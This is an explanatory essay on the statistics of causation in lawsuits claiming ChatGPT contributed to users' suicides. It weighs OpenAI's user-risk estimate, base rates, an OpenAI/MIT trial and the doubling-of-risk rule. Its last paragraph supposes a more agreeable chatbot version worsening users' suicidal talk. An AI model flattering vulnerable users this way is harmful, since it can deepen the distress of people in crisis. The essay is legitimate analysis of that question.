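The lawyers who sought coordination in San Francisco claimed that ChatGPT and similar chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users." Their petition is included in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The facts of one case cannot support such a broad claim. It concerns general causation, or what a product can do, which lawyers distinguish from specific causation, or what the product did to one person. Studies of many users bear mainly on general causation.

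Tuquero reports that in October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent." That is 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. The estimate does not measure whether ChatGPT caused harm, because it includes no comparison with similar people who did not use a chatbot. Many of these users would have been suicidal without ChatGPT, and some may have been safer for talking to it.

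Small errors in detection could also change the figure greatly. Suppose 0.05% of users were in this group, and OpenAI's method found all of them but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 other users. The estimate would be about 0.15%, three times the true share. If the method instead missed many people who avoid the word "suicide," the true share could be higher than the estimate.

The estimate is better evidence of what OpenAI knew. The company would struggle to argue that suicidal conversations on ChatGPT were unforeseeable after October 2025. That would matter in the case of Mathias Habib, who died in April 2026. The Raines would need earlier internal figures because Adam died in April 2025.

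ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, so some will die by suicide after using it even if it has no effect on them. About 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. At that rate, there would be about 72,000 suicides a year among ChatGPT's weekly users. Dozens of lawsuits therefore cannot establish general causation, and researchers need to know whether the suicide rate among users is higher than it would be without ChatGPT.

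In a 2025 trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks, either by typing or with one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Participants who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and socialize less.

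The trial randomized the type of conversation but not the amount of use. People who were already lonely may have chosen to talk to the chatbot longer, so the result on heavy use is a correlation. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show what would have happened without one. It also included no minors, lasted only four weeks and did not measure suicide. An expert could cite it to show that heavy use and isolation often go together, but that is consistent with both the Raines' account and OpenAI's.

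A study that did measure harm could help with an individual case if the effect was large enough. Let *R* be the risk among heavy users divided by the risk among otherwise similar people. If the study is sound and the extra risk is spread evenly, the probability that chatbot use caused a given heavy user's harm is:

(*R* − 1) / *R*

If *R* is 1.5, the probability is 33%, which is too low for a plaintiff with no other evidence. If *R* is 3, it is 67%. The probability reaches 50% when *R* is 2, and some American courts have used a doubling of risk as a rough threshold in cases about drugs and chemicals. Neither OpenAI's estimate nor the MIT trial provides a value of *R* for suicide. A plaintiff with an unusually clear transcript might still win with a low *R*, because jurors would know much more about that person than they could learn from an average.

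The best population evidence may already be in OpenAI's files. The company has tested new versions of ChatGPT by giving them to randomly chosen groups of users before a full release. If one group received a more agreeable version, researchers could compare how often users in each group later expressed suicidal thoughts or stopped mentioning friends. Random assignment would tend to balance out differences in the users' earlier health. Suicides would probably be too rare to compare in such a test, and OpenAI would not learn of most deaths. But the comparison could show whether a design choice changed what users wrote. In a single user's transcript, that effect cannot be separated from the course of the user's illness.
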